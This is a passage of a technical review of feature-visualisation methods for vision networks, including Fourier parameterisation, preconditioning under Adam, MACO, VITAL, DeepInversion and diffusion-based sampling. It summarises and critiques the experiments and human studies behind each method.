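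For InceptionV3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, the same method produced only dashed textures for soccer balls and golf balls. The textures reminded Li and colleagues of grass, so they tested the network on photographs of grass without any balls. It classified almost all of them as balls, most often golf balls, while ResNet-50 and VGG19 tended to classify them as animals. Li and colleagues published few examples, but this is a better test than judging the synthesised images alone, because photographs could confirm the link between grass and balls that the images suggested, even though the images did not look like balls.

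Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025) used these techniques in *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* to study a transformer-based network that sends each image patch along its own route through a set of modules. They synthesised images that would follow the same routes as a given photograph, combining 6-pixel shifts, rotations, scaling, random noise and a penalty on squared differences. The patches are 16 pixels wide, so the shifts alone cover too few offsets to cancel the patch grid completely. The resulting images look natural enough to show peppers, a hummingbird and a dog, but the network classified the peppers as a spotlight. The objective was to match routes, not the class, so the optimisation didn't fail, but the result shows that a clean image can look like one thing to a person and be classified as another.

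The noise in this recipe starts strong and falls to zero by the last step. It is equally strong at every frequency, while the content of a natural-looking image is weakest at high frequencies, so the noise masks fine detail the most. Large shapes can form early, and the details follow as the noise fades.

### From coarse to fine

One can also impose this coarse-to-fine order directly by starting with a small image and enlarging it during the optimisation. A small image cannot contain fine patterns, so high frequencies become available only once the large shapes are in place. Unlike a penalty, this method doesn't restrict the final stage, so it relies on gradient ascent to refine the existing shapes instead of covering them with high-frequency noise.

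In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested the approach on a model of the human brain. Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts the activity a brain scan would record at about 20,000 points on the cortex while a person watches a video. Its visual input comes from V-JEPA 2, a vision transformer trained on video. Bladon and Bent synthesised still images that maximised the predicted activity in one brain region minus the average activity elsewhere, with a small penalty on the image's energy.

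For the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, increasing the image size from 64 to 128 to 256 pixels gave a selectivity of 13.33, compared with 3.59 when starting at full size. This is weak evidence of a better image, because selectivity is the predicted activity in the target region divided by the average over the other regions studied, and that average can be close to zero, which makes the ratio unstable. In the main greyscale experiment, the predictions for the other six regions range from −0.147 to 0.189 and average 0.006. Dividing the face area's 0.339 by this average gives a selectivity of about 55, but a drop of 0.04 in one of the other regions would make the ratio negative. In greyscale, the three-stage schedule was not clearly better than staying at 64 by 64 throughout, so Bladon and Bent used the simpler version for their main results.

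The simpler version has a hard frequency cut-off. A 64 by 64 grid of Fourier coefficients holds at most 32 cycles across the image, so after enlargement to 256 pixels the shortest wave is 8 pixels long. The final step, which squeezes the values into the valid brightness range, can add some faster variation. With identical settings, the images still differed between brain regions. Those for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, contained small oriented edges, those for V4, a later area, contained curves two to three times as large, and those for the face area contained eyes, noses and mouths.

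Bladon and Bent also compared greyscale and colour images at the same cut-off. The predicted activity was almost the same, 0.339 in greyscale and 0.343 in colour, but the colour image had a pink and teal tint and a fine texture over the face. The two attribute the texture to the extra freedom of three colour channels and consider the greyscale score a more faithful measure of the response to a face. The scores alone can't confirm that, since removing the colour lowered the predicted activity by only about 1%.

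The greyscale image also raised the predicted activity about four times as much as a photograph of a real face, which scored 0.080. This comparison uses only one photograph, and the activity was predicted by a model rather than measured in a brain. Bladon and Bent regard the optimised images as adversarial super-stimuli, more effective than anything natural. The highest-scoring images were not always the most face-like, and Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five face images in their main figure with the clearest face the method had produced. Gradient ascent found images far outside the range of ordinary photographs even without waves shorter than 8 pixels.

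## What changes when the image is optimised in Fourier space?

Penalties and blurs act on the image, and random shifts act on the objective. Fourier parameterisation leaves both alone and changes the variables that the optimiser adjusts. These are no longer pixel values but complex numbers $z$, one for each wave, from which the program computes the image:

$$x=\mathcal F^{-1}(w\odot z)$$

Here $\mathcal F^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication, and $w$ contains a fixed weight for each frequency, usually large for low frequencies and small for high ones. If no weight is zero, every image still corresponds to some $z$, so the method excludes no images and only changes the direction of gradient steps.

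### From the gradient to a filtered gradient

Let $g$ be the ordinary input gradient, and scale $\mathcal F$ so that it preserves lengths. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $w\odot\mathcal F g$. A plain gradient step with step size $\eta$ adds $\eta\,w\odot\mathcal F g$ to $z$, and turning the result back into an image multiplies it by $w$ a second time:

$$\Delta x=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(w\odot\eta\,w\odot\mathcal F g\big)=\eta\,\mathcal F^{-1}\big(w^2\odot\mathcal F g\big)$$

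The image therefore moves along the input gradient with each frequency component multiplied by $w^2$. With $w=1/f$, this factor is 400 for a wave of 0.05 cycles per pixel and 4 for a wave of 0.5, so the lower-frequency wave grows a hundred times as fast for the same gradient.

If every weight is 1, the filter has no effect and $\Delta x=\eta g$, the same step as gradient ascent on the pixels. The usual software scaling of the transform changes only the step size. For plain gradient ascent, the benefit therefore comes entirely from the weights, and the Fourier basis is just a convenient place to apply them.

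Rescaling the directions of a search in this way is called preconditioning. Researchers used it before anyone described it in these terms. *Feature Visualization* credits Audun Øygard with blurring the gradient in 2015 and Alexander Mordvintsev with normalising its frequencies in 2016. Blurring the gradient with a Gaussian of width 1 pixel is the same as choosing $w^2=e^{-2\pi^2f^2}$, which favours the slow wave over the fast one by a factor of about 130. Blurring the image at every step gave a factor of about 2,700, because the losses compound from one step to the next.

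Mordvintsev's method, Laplacian pyramid normalisation, splits the gradient into bands from coarse to fine, rescales each band to a similar strength and adds the bands back together. The amount of rescaling depends on the current gradient, so *Feature Visualization* compares the method to an adaptive learning rate.

### What Adam does to the weights

Most programs use an adaptive optimiser instead of plain gradient steps. The usual choice is Adam, which keeps running averages $m$ of each variable's gradient and $v$ of the gradient's square, and moves the variable by $\eta\,m/\sqrt v$. Dividing by $\sqrt v$ cancels the size of the gradient, leaving only its sign on the first step.

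In Fourier space, Adam cancels the factor of $w$ from the backward pass, but the factor from turning $z$ back into an image remains. The effective filter is therefore $w$ instead of $w^2$, and it no longer acts on the gradient's own spectrum, because Adam evens that out too.

In this example, the gradient along a row of pixels has a Fourier coefficient four times as large at 0.5 cycles per pixel as at 0.05. The table compares the image's coefficients at these two frequencies after one step from a blank start.

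| Variables and optimiser | Slow coefficient divided by fast coefficient |
|---|---|
| Pixels, plain gradient | 0.25 |
| Fourier, $w=1$, plain gradient | 0.25 |
| Fourier, $w=1/f$, plain gradient | 25 |
| Pixels, Adam | 0 |
| Fourier, $w=1$, Adam | 1 |
| Fourier, $w=1/f$, Adam | 10 |

The slow wave's component in the step is zero because the fast wave alternates strongly enough to determine the gradient's sign at every pixel. This agrees with *Feature Visualization*, which compared several directions of steepest ascent and found that the one based on the sign of each pixel's gradient increased high frequencies.

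With Adam, the basis does matter. *SONIC* (2025), which fills in missing parts of images by optimising the spectrum of a generator's starting noise, makes the same point formally. The Fourier transform preserves lengths up to a constant, and the search takes a different path because Adam rescales each coordinate separately. But an unweighted transform with Adam only flattens the spectrum of the step. In a two-dimensional image, a flat spectrum, like that of white noise, has three quarters of its energy above a quarter of a cycle per pixel along at least one axis. Flattening therefore helps if the finest waves dominated the gradient, but adds high-frequency noise if the gradient was already smooth.

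Some recent papers credit the Fourier transform itself with suppressing artifacts. Zhu and Cangelosi write that their formulation "inherently suppresses high-frequency artifacts", but their equation, $x=\mathcal F^{-1}(z)$, has no weights, and their published algorithm takes plain gradient steps. As written, the method is equivalent to gradient ascent in pixel space. The algorithm also shifts, scales and rotates the image at random, which could explain why their pictures of ladybugs and pineapples are recognisable. Their experiments compare networks rather than parameterisations, so they can't separate the effect of the Fourier transform from that of the random transformations.

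Direct comparisons are rare. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) compared three ways of parameterising the image: as pixels, with an unweighted Fourier transform, and with a transform weighted by frequency energy. Image quality differed notably between them. The paper aimed to recover the objective used to produce a finished image, and this worked equally well with all three, so at least for that algorithm, the ugly images held as much information about the network as the attractive ones.

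*Feature Accentuation* (2024) alters a real photograph to strengthen whatever a feature responds to in it. One example compares three parameterisations on the same task. The pixel version drifted towards adversarial noise, while the Fourier version and MACO made meaningful changes.

### Whitening, colour and the 2017 recipe

*Feature Visualization* chose the weights to "whiten" $z$, so that across photographs its entries are uncorrelated and have the same typical size. The Fourier transform removes the correlations between positions, because the correlation between a pixel and its left neighbour is about the same everywhere in a photograph, and a relation that is the same everywhere becomes a separate multiplication at each frequency. Dividing each coefficient by its typical magnitude then makes their typical sizes equal, so $w = \sqrt{S(f)}$, where $S(f)$ is the power spectrum of photographs.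 The filter $w^2$ is therefore $S(f)$, the same filter that the spectrum-matched penalty produced.

Colours need separate treatment because red, green and blue mostly rise and fall together. If $C$ is the covariance of the three channels in the training photographs, a matrix $A$ with $AA^\top=C$ lets us write each colour as $A$ times three uncorrelated variables. A plain gradient step in these variables multiplies the colour gradient by $C$, just as it multiplies the gradient at each frequency by $w^2$. Cowsik and colleagues publish the matrix they used. Its first column changes all three channels by nearly the same amount, 0.26 or 0.27, so it controls brightness. The second changes red and blue by 0.09 each, in opposite directions. The third changes green by −0.05 and red and blue by small positive amounts. The squared lengths of the columns imply that plain gradient ascent would change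 brightness about 13 times as fast as the red–blue balance and 56 times as fast as the green balance. Adam reduces these ratios to about 4 and 7.5. Without decorrelation, the optimisation can freely produce garish colours that are rare in photographs.

In its full recipe, *Feature Visualization* optimises colour-decorrelated Fourier coefficients with Adam for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step it pads the image by 16 pixels to avoid edge artifacts, applies its usual random shifts, scaling and rotation, and then crops the padding.

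The article reports that images optimised in the decorrelated space seem much better and develop faster, and that adding the transformations improves them further. It also notes that a fair comparison is hard because each variant needs its own settings.

### Does preconditioning regularise, or only speed up the search?

*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up gradient ascent or also changes the image it reaches. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so it may have been moving slowly towards the same result. But with all other regularisers turned off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns.

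The gradient with respect to $z$ is $w\odot\mathcal F g$, which is zero only where $g$ is zero, so preconditioning neither creates nor removes local maxima. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), on visualising features inside diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise), similarly describes one of its techniques as biasing the search towards smooth directions without moving the local maxima. Whether the search reaches a different image depends on what the maxima look like.

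Suppose first that the response has a single peak, with a best strength for each wave and the same curvature in every direction. At each step, plain gradient ascent closes a fixed share of each wave's remaining gap to its best strength, and that share is proportional to $w^2$. If the slow wave closes 4% of its gap per step, the fast one closes 0.04%. After 256 steps, the slow wave has all but reached its best strength, while the fast one has covered 10% of its distance. The fast wave has covered 64% after 2,560 steps and nearly all of it after 10,000. In this case, preconditioning changes only the order in which the waves reach their best strengths, and the image looks cleaner because the optimisation stopped before the fast wave reached its own.

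Now suppose that many images give the same maximum response. Let $s$ be the strength of a slow wave and $v$ that of a fast one, and let the response depend only on $s+4v$ and peak when that sum is 1. Starting from a blank image, the gradient always points in the direction $(1,4)$, so plain ascent stops at $s=0.06$ and $v=0.24$, where the image is mostly fast wave. If steps in $v$ are made a hundred times smaller, ascent stops at $s=0.86$ and $v=0.03$, where the image is mostly slow wave. Both images give the maximum response, and the gradient is zero at both, so more steps would not change either one.

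The linear detector has no peak at all. After $T$ steps of plain ascent from a blank image, its image has the coefficients

$$X_f=\eta\,T\,w_f^2\,W_f$$

where $W_f$ are the coefficients of the detector's weights. With $w^2=S(f)$ this is the optimum under the spectrum-matched penalty with $\lambda=1/(\eta T)$. Preconditioning followed by early stopping is then a penalty in all but name, with the number of steps in place of the penalty weight.

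A real neuron probably resembles the second and third cases more than the first. Its response is a single number that depends on some 150,000 pixel values, so a great many images should produce any given response, and many logits keep rising for as long as the optimisation runs. In practice, preconditioning is therefore a weak regulariser. It selects among images that produce equal activation but can't rule out one that produces higher activation, so a fine pattern will eventually appear if the gradient keeps pointing towards it.

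Some methods deliberately weaken the filter during optimisation. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* blurs the gradient strongly at first and then less and less, so that coarse structure forms before fine detail. By the end, the filter does little to suppress the finest patterns, and the method also relies on random transformations and a total-variation penalty.

### MACO: fixed magnitudes, free phases

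Fel and colleagues argue that the 2017 method fails on modern networks however many transformations one adds. According to them, the boost for low frequencies stops working when the network is too deep, and high frequencies eventually appear in the image. Consistent with this, they measured an excess of high frequencies in images synthesised for a vision transformer but not in those for LeNet or VGG. But these networks differ in much more than depth, so it is unclear whether depth is the cause.

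Their remedy replaces the preference for low frequencies with a hard constraint. MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation) fixes the magnitude of every Fourier coefficient and searches only over the phases:

$$\varphi^\star=\arg\max_\varphi\;\mathbb E_\tau\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

where $r$ is the average magnitude at each frequency in a collection of photographs, $a$ is the response to maximise and $\tau$ is a random transformation. The procedure is short:

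1. Transform the photographs of a collection such as ImageNet and average their magnitudes to get $r$. This is needed only once.
2. Combine $r$ with the current phases $\varphi$ and apply the inverse transform to get an image.
3. Add uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to every pixel.
4. Cut out a random crop, on average 25% of the image, and resize it.
5. Feed the crop to the network and compute the gradient of the response with respect to the phases.
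6. Update the phases with NAdam, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 1.0.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until 256 updates are done, then apply the inverse transform a final time.

There is no penalty weight to tune, and there are half as many variables to optimise. The two random transformations replace the ten or so used in the older method.

Under this constraint, the linear detector's score is $\sum_f r_f\,|W_f|\cos(\varphi_f-\arg W_f)$, which is largest when every phase matches the detector's own. The best image therefore has the magnitudes of an average photograph and the phases of the detector. Unlike a penalty or a preconditioner, the constraint stops the highest-frequency waves from growing, however large $|W_f|$ is at those frequencies.

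The waves can still line up, though. If the power of photographs falls exactly as $1/f^2$, each doubling of frequency holds about the same share of the variation, and in an image 224 pixels wide, the waves above a quarter of a cycle per pixel hold about 15% of it. In a photograph, that energy forms edges. In a MACO image, the optimiser can arrange it in whatever way best raises the objective. The fixed magnitudes ensure a natural spectrum but, as with the phase-scrambled photograph, that does very little to determine what the picture contains.

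Fel and colleagues also get a transparency mask with almost no extra computation. The program already computes the gradient with respect to the pixels to update the phases, so it stores these gradients and averages them over the run. Regions where the average is small become transparent, which hides the filler that the fixed spectrum creates there.

### Scores for realism and transfer

For the main comparison, Fel and colleagues synthesised images for 500 ImageNet classes on each of three networks: a standard vision transformer (ViT), FlexiViT (a transformer that accepts different patch sizes) and ResNet50V2. They compared MACO with the 2017 Fourier method and with optimisation in pixel space, both of which used the same ten transformations.

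The plausibility score is the distance between a synthesised image and real photographs of its class, measured in the intermediate layers of a network. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of all the synthesised images with those of real ones in the feature space of Inception v3. The last two rows show transfer, measured as the average accuracy of six other classifiers in predicting the class of each image.

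| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| | Pixels | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| | Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| | Pixels | 247 | 269 | 346 |
| Transfer (higher is better) | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| | Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

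MACO scores best in every comparison, but its margins vary widely. On ResNet50V2 its FID is only 2% better than the Fourier method's, while its transfer accuracy is more than twice as high. The transfer result is the most convincing, because plausibility and FID scores both improve when images are closer to photographs, and MACO has the spectrum of a photograph built in. But the classifiers all learned from similar photographs and may share fragile features, so high transfer accuracy doesn't prove that a person would recognise the object.

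The same table also compares the 2017 parameterisation with pixels under equal transformations, which is rarely done. The 2017 parameterisation scores 3% to 5% better on plausibility, and its FID is better on two networks and slightly worse on the third. On these networks, the transformations may account for most of the cleanness people associate with the 2017 method's images.

### What the ablation adds

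A second experiment, on FlexiViT, removed the parts of MACO one after another. Each row also lacks everything removed in the rows above it. The plausibility values are on a different scale from those in the main comparison.

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO with mask, crops and noise | 572 | 211 | 5.1 |
| Without the mask | 618 | 208 | 5.1 |
| Also without crops | 680 | 299 | 8.2 |
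| Also without noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with transformations | 673 | 259 | 3.2 |
| Fourier without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

With less augmentation, both methods produce images with higher logits but less realism. Fel and colleagues describe this as an inherent trade-off between optimisation quality and plausibility, because images close to natural ones do not necessarily maximise the logit. Activation is therefore a poor way to rank visualisations, since the image most people would discard has the highest activation.

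The table also suggests that the magnitude constraint does less on its own than the method's name implies. Without crops and noise, MACO has slightly better plausibility than the Fourier method without transformations but a worse FID, and it scores worse on both than the Fourier method with transformations. Removing the crops worsens FID the most. A random crop moves the image much farther than a few pixels of jitter and also enlarges it, so a pattern that depends on the network's downsampling grid rarely lines up with that grid twice. The constraint seems to need the crops, perhaps because it controls the strength of the fine waves but not their arrangement, which the crops restrict.

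### The human study

Fel and colleagues then tested whether the images help people predict what a network responds to. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 whose answers were significantly worse than chance, leaving 174. Each trial showed two copies of the same photograph, each with a grey square covering a different part. One square covered the part whose removal lowered the class score the most, and the other covered a different object or another part of the same object. Participants had to say which copy the network gave the higher class score.

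One group had no other help. Each of the other three groups also saw four synthesised images of the class, made with the 2017 method, MACO, or MACO and its mask. Everyone did 57 trials covering 19 classes, such as peacock, broccoli and cowboy boot, on each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. The researchers had made the task harder after a pilot with 42 people, in which those without images were already right 83% of the time.

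The results are differences in log-odds, each with a standard error of 0.13. The last column converts them to accuracy for an imaginary person who would get 60% right without any images.

| Images shown | Gain over no images (log-odds) | Accuracy, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 79% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 75% |
| 2017 Fourier method | about 0.26, not significant | 66% |

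Both versions of MACO helped significantly more than the 2017 method, by 0.66 without the mask and 0.43 with it. The study found no significant difference between the 2017 method and no images. The other published differences imply that the 2017 method scored 0.26 higher than no images. This is about twice the standard error, so the data are compatible with a small benefit as well as with none. The mask did not help, and MACO scored somewhat higher without it, though not significantly.

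Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models and that the older 2017 method doesn't. The claim about MACO has good support. But the statistical model they selected assumes that each method helps equally on all three networks, and a model that let the benefit vary by network scored almost the same on their selection criterion. The study therefore gives no evidence that the 2017 method works on VGG16 but fails on a transformer, although it did find the transformer harder to interpret overall.

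Every unit in the task was an output class with an everyday name, so someone who recognises broccoli in the synthesised images can pick the copy in which the broccoli is visible without learning anything about how this network detects it. The result could be quite different for a channel in a middle layer, which has no name to guess.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. Realistic images are not necessarily good explanations. Their three scores apply only to output classes, and none is sufficient alone. If a network relies on something unnatural, such as a spurious cue, an image that reveals it may have to depart from the natural spectrum, which MACO forbids. Their images also become more abstract as the networks grow more complex.

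### Recent uses

Since then, Fourier weights have become routine, usually alongside other regularisers. Cowsik and colleagues set the weight to the inverse of the larger of the horizontal and vertical frequencies and ran Adam for 2,048 steps. They note that a smaller weight lowers the effective learning rate on high frequencies, which is the correct description for Adam. They also kept a total-variation penalty and decaying noise, evidently because they didn't trust the weights to be enough.

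*Back to the Baseline* (2025) uses Fourier-space optimisation to find a baseline image for testing attribution maps, rather than to visualise features. Many of these tests delete the supposedly important pixels and fill the gaps with a baseline, such as black or a blur, and the choice of baseline affects the result. To find an image that carries no information for the network, the paper optimises the image until the input to the last layer is zero and only that layer's constant terms produce the logits.

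*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied the technique to microscope images of nerve cells grown from healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease. The paper used weights of $1/f^\alpha$, with four values of $\alpha$, four jitter sizes and three random starts, 48 combinations in all. With Adam, the smallest exponent, 0.4, favours a wave of 0.05 cycles per pixel over one of 0.5 by a factor of only 2.5, while the largest, 1.6, favours it by a factor of 40.

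Park and colleagues present this range as a way to control visual granularity, and report structures that a biologist would recognise, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus. However, someone still has to decide which granularity to trust. The average spectrum of photographs suggests an exponent near 1, but fluorescent organelles on a dark background may have a different spectrum.

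In most of these applications, nobody knows what the optimised image should look like. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) did know in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, because they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with one class secretly relabelled as another, for instance with all the airplanes labelled as ships. They then searched for an image that each classifier confidently assigned to a known class, even though the classifier's internal features for that image matched none of the known classes.

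Using $1/f^\alpha$ weights, Yang and colleagues recovered cross shapes for hidden airplanes, cat-like faces, deer with antlers, green textures for frogs and triangular sails for ships, across all 90 combinations of hidden and target class. This is better evidence than an attractive picture of a known class, because the shapes must have come from the network. But Yang and colleagues knew what was hidden when they judged the images. They also did not test other exponents or pixel-space optimisation, so the contribution of the Fourier weights is unknown.

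The least favourable result for MACO comes from Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They visualised 100 internal features of DINOv3, a large vision model trained without labels, and asked four people to rate, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept. MACO averaged 1.92, and their own method, which steers a diffusion model, averaged 2.92. They also report that MACO's images often had high-frequency artifacts.

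That complaint is surprising because MACO fixes every Fourier magnitude at the value typical of natural images. The artifacts would have to come from how the phases align. The low ratings are consistent with the suspicion that MACO works less well on features that are hard to name.

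## Do learned priors work better than spectral constraints?

An image can have the spectrum of a photograph and still consist of dozens of dog eyes. If $n$ copies of an eye lie at random positions, the power spectrum is on average that of a single eye multiplied by $n$, so its shape does not change. Fixing the magnitudes, as MACO does, therefore rules out exact tilings, whose energy is concentrated at a few frequencies, but does little to discourage scattered repeats. Gradient ascent favours these repeats because an eye detector applied across the whole image responds more to twenty eyes than to two. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports highly repetitive patterns in images from MACO and the 2017 Fourier method, on both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

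Learned priors replace the constraint on frequencies with information learned from real photographs. The images are usually easier to recognise, but it is harder to tell how much of each image comes from the network being explained.

### Searching inside an image generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched through the inputs of an image generator instead of through images. Their generator $G$ turns a code $y$, a list of numbers, into a picture. They used generators that two of them, Dosovitskiy and Brox, had trained in earlier work to reconstruct photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet, while fooling a second network that tried to tell reconstructions from photographs. With all weights fixed, they solved

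$$\max_y\;\Phi_h(G(y))-\lambda\lVert y\rVert$$

where $\Phi_h$ is the response of neuron $h$. They also kept every entry of the code within a range based on real photographs, which improved the images substantially.

Like Fourier parameterisation, this method filters the input gradient. By the chain rule, a small gradient step on the code (ignoring the penalty) moves the image by $\eta\,JJ^\top g$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $g$ is the input gradient and $J$ contains the derivatives of the generator's pixels with respect to the code. Fourier parameterisation has the fixed filter $w^2$ in place of $JJ^\top$. The generator's filter changes with the image and is far more restrictive. The code that worked best has 4,096 entries, so each step can move the image in at most 4,096 independent directions, out of roughly 150,000. If the generator cannot produce a checkerboard, none will appear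 in the image, however strongly the neuron would respond to one.

Codes from convolutional layers produced images with repeated fragments. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this happens because each entry controls only a small region, so nothing determines whether the picture should contain one robin or four. Codes from fully connected layers, where each entry depends on the whole image, produced coherent objects. Image quality was best for CaffeNet itself and worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, which have different architectures. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) added a prior on the code, which made the images more realistic and more varied.

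### Matching the activations of real images

DeepInversion, the method of *Dreaming to Distill* (2019), takes its prior from the network under study. Batch normalisation layers store the mean and variance of every channel over the training photographs. While raising the class score, DeepInversion penalises a batch of synthetic images for departing from the stored values:

$$R(x)=\sum_l\lVert\mu_l(x)-\hat\mu_l\rVert_2+\lVert\sigma^2_l(x)-\hat\sigma^2_l\rVert_2$$

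Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma^2_l$ are the means and variances in layer $l$, and the hats mark the stored values. The method was designed to make training data for a second network when the original data are unavailable, so it needs no photographs. It doesn't work on standard vision transformers, which have no batch normalisation. *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer* (2021) points out that the method assumes the statistics in each layer are Gaussian.

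VITAL drops that assumption and compares whole distributions:

1. Pick 50 photographs of the class at random. For an internal neuron, pick the 50 photograph patches that excite it most.
2. Run them through the network. For each channel in a few chosen layers, sort the activations and average the sorted lists over the 50 images.
3. Run the synthetic image, which starts as noise, through the network and rank its activations in each channel.
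4. Give the position with the highest activation the highest value on the averaged list as its target, the next position the next value, and so on.
5. Follow the gradient of the mean squared difference between activations and targets, shifting the image at random at each step.

Suppose an eye channel covers four positions and real photographs contain one eye, so the averaged list of activations is 0, 0, 0, 8. A picture full of eyes has activations 8, 8, 8, 8, and its VITAL error is 48. A picture with two weaker eyes could have activations −1.46, −1.46, 5.46, 5.46. These have the same mean (2) and variance (12) as the averaged list, so DeepInversion's penalty is zero, while VITAL's error is about 10.

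Sorting discards position, much as a magnitude spectrum discards phase. An eye on a dog's knee gives this channel the same sorted list as an eye on its face. Only deeper layers, whose units cover larger regions, can distinguish the two. Consistent with this, Görgün and colleagues report that people had trouble with VITAL's images of complex scenes, such as "ambulance", and that its Persian cat had an unrealistic structure.

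A channel that detects grass may be active in most photographs of birds even if the neuron being explained responds only to beaks. For internal neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before sorting. It computes these scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a neuron's response backwards and divides it among the units that contributed to it.

Matching distributions doesn't remove all the fine patterns. When Görgün and colleagues matched only early layers, they got colours and textures. Matching deeper layers gave recognisable shapes but more high-frequency noise, as expected if the gradient passes through more downsampling steps. The full loss includes penalties on total variation and squared pixel values to reduce the remaining noise.

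### VITAL's scores

Görgün and colleagues used five networks to synthesise images for ImageNet classes. In the table, "own accuracy" is the share of images that the visualised network assigns to the intended class. The CLIP score is the share for which CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, picks the right class name.

| Method | ResNet50: own accuracy | ResNet50: FID | ResNet50: CLIP | ViT-L-16: CLIP |
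|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21% | 422 | 7% | 2% |
| MACO | 29% | 361 | 13% | 4% |
| DeepInversion, batches of 64 | 100% | 36 | 30% | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 67% | 68% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69% | 65% |

The CLIP score is the most informative, because FID measures nearly the same thing that VITAL optimises. DeepInversion depends heavily on its batch size. Its CLIP score falls to 5% when it generates one image at a time, probably because a single image can't have the variety of a whole training set.

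MACO's low scores are suspicious, though. It maximises the class score directly, yet ResNet50 recognises only 29% of its images, whereas Fel and colleagues reported that six other classifiers recognised 91% of MACO's images for a closely related network. The results for internal neurons are also odd, because methods that maximise activation should easily beat photographs. When compared with each of a neuron's 50 most activating photographs, MACO's image activated the neuron more strongly only about 26% of the time, compared with 31% for the Fourier method and 56% for VITAL. The Fourier baseline also used MACO's settings instead of the 2017 recipe, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

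In the first of two user studies, 58 people rated images of classes and internal neurons and described unlabelled class images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The median similarity between people's descriptions and the true class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods.

The second study, with 42 people, used a multiple-choice task like that of Fel and colleagues. For classes, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100% correct, MACO 93% and the Fourier method 90%. If each method received 42 answers, MACO's score would mean three wrong answers. For internal neurons, VITAL reached 95%, MACO 89% and the Fourier method 87%. The open descriptions are better evidence, because nearly everyone got the multiple-choice questions right with any method.

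VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO and one to three minutes for DeepInversion. VITAL takes two to three minutes for internal neurons.

It is less clear what these scores tell us about the network, because VITAL's standard objective for a class doesn't contain the class score. The class affects the objective only through the choice of photographs. An image for "tiger" therefore shows what the network's layers retain from photographs of tigers, not which parts of a tiger lead to the answer "tiger". When Görgün and colleagues added relevance scores for the mushroom class "agaric", only the cap and the colour of its spores remained. They describe this as a trade-off between an image that people understand and one that is faithful to the model's reasoning. The scores in the table are for the version without relevance.

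### Sampling from a tilted distribution

Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the activation of a feature. Zhou and colleagues start instead by asking which distribution $q$ is closest to $p$ among all those whose average activation is at least $m$.

$$\min_q\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_q[s(x)]\ge m$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$ is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over samples from $q$, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. At the optimum, $\log(q/p)$ equals $\beta s(x)$ plus a constant, so

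$$q_\beta(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

The number $\beta$ depends on $m$ and sets how strongly the feature tilts the distribution. Zhou and colleagues call this the KL-minimal soft-constraint principle.

In one dimension the result is easy to work out. Let $p$ be a standard normal distribution and let the activation be $x$ itself. Then

$$e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{\beta x}=e^{\beta^2/2}\,e^{-(x-\beta)^2/2}$$

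so the tilted distribution is a normal distribution with the same spread, centred on $\beta$. Plain maximisation of $x$ runs to infinity. Maximising $\beta x-x^2/2$, which adds a penalty matched to the prior, stops at $\beta$ but returns that single point without any of the variation around it.

The loss of variation matters much more in high dimensions. For example, a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 input values. If these are independent standard normal values and the activation equals the first, the tilted distribution shifts the first value by $\beta$ and leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so a typical sample has a length of about 388. The penalised maximum sets all the other values to zero. Zhou and colleagues prove that a sample from the untilted distribution has less than half the typical length with probability at most $e^{-9d/64}$ in $d$ dimensions, or about $e^{-21{,}000}$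 here. Photographs don't follow a normal distribution, but the example shows how the single best image can be unlike any typical one.

The principle also differs from collecting photographs above an activation threshold. In the one-dimensional case, keeping only values above 2 gives an average of 2.37, and 73% of the kept values lie between 2 and 2.5. This selection has a divergence of 3.78 from the original distribution, compared with 2.82 for a tilt with the same average.

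To draw images from $q_\beta$, Zhou and colleagues steer a diffusion model as it removes noise. Their method, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished image $\hat x_0$ at each step, measures the feature's activation on that estimate, and nudges the noisy image along the gradient:

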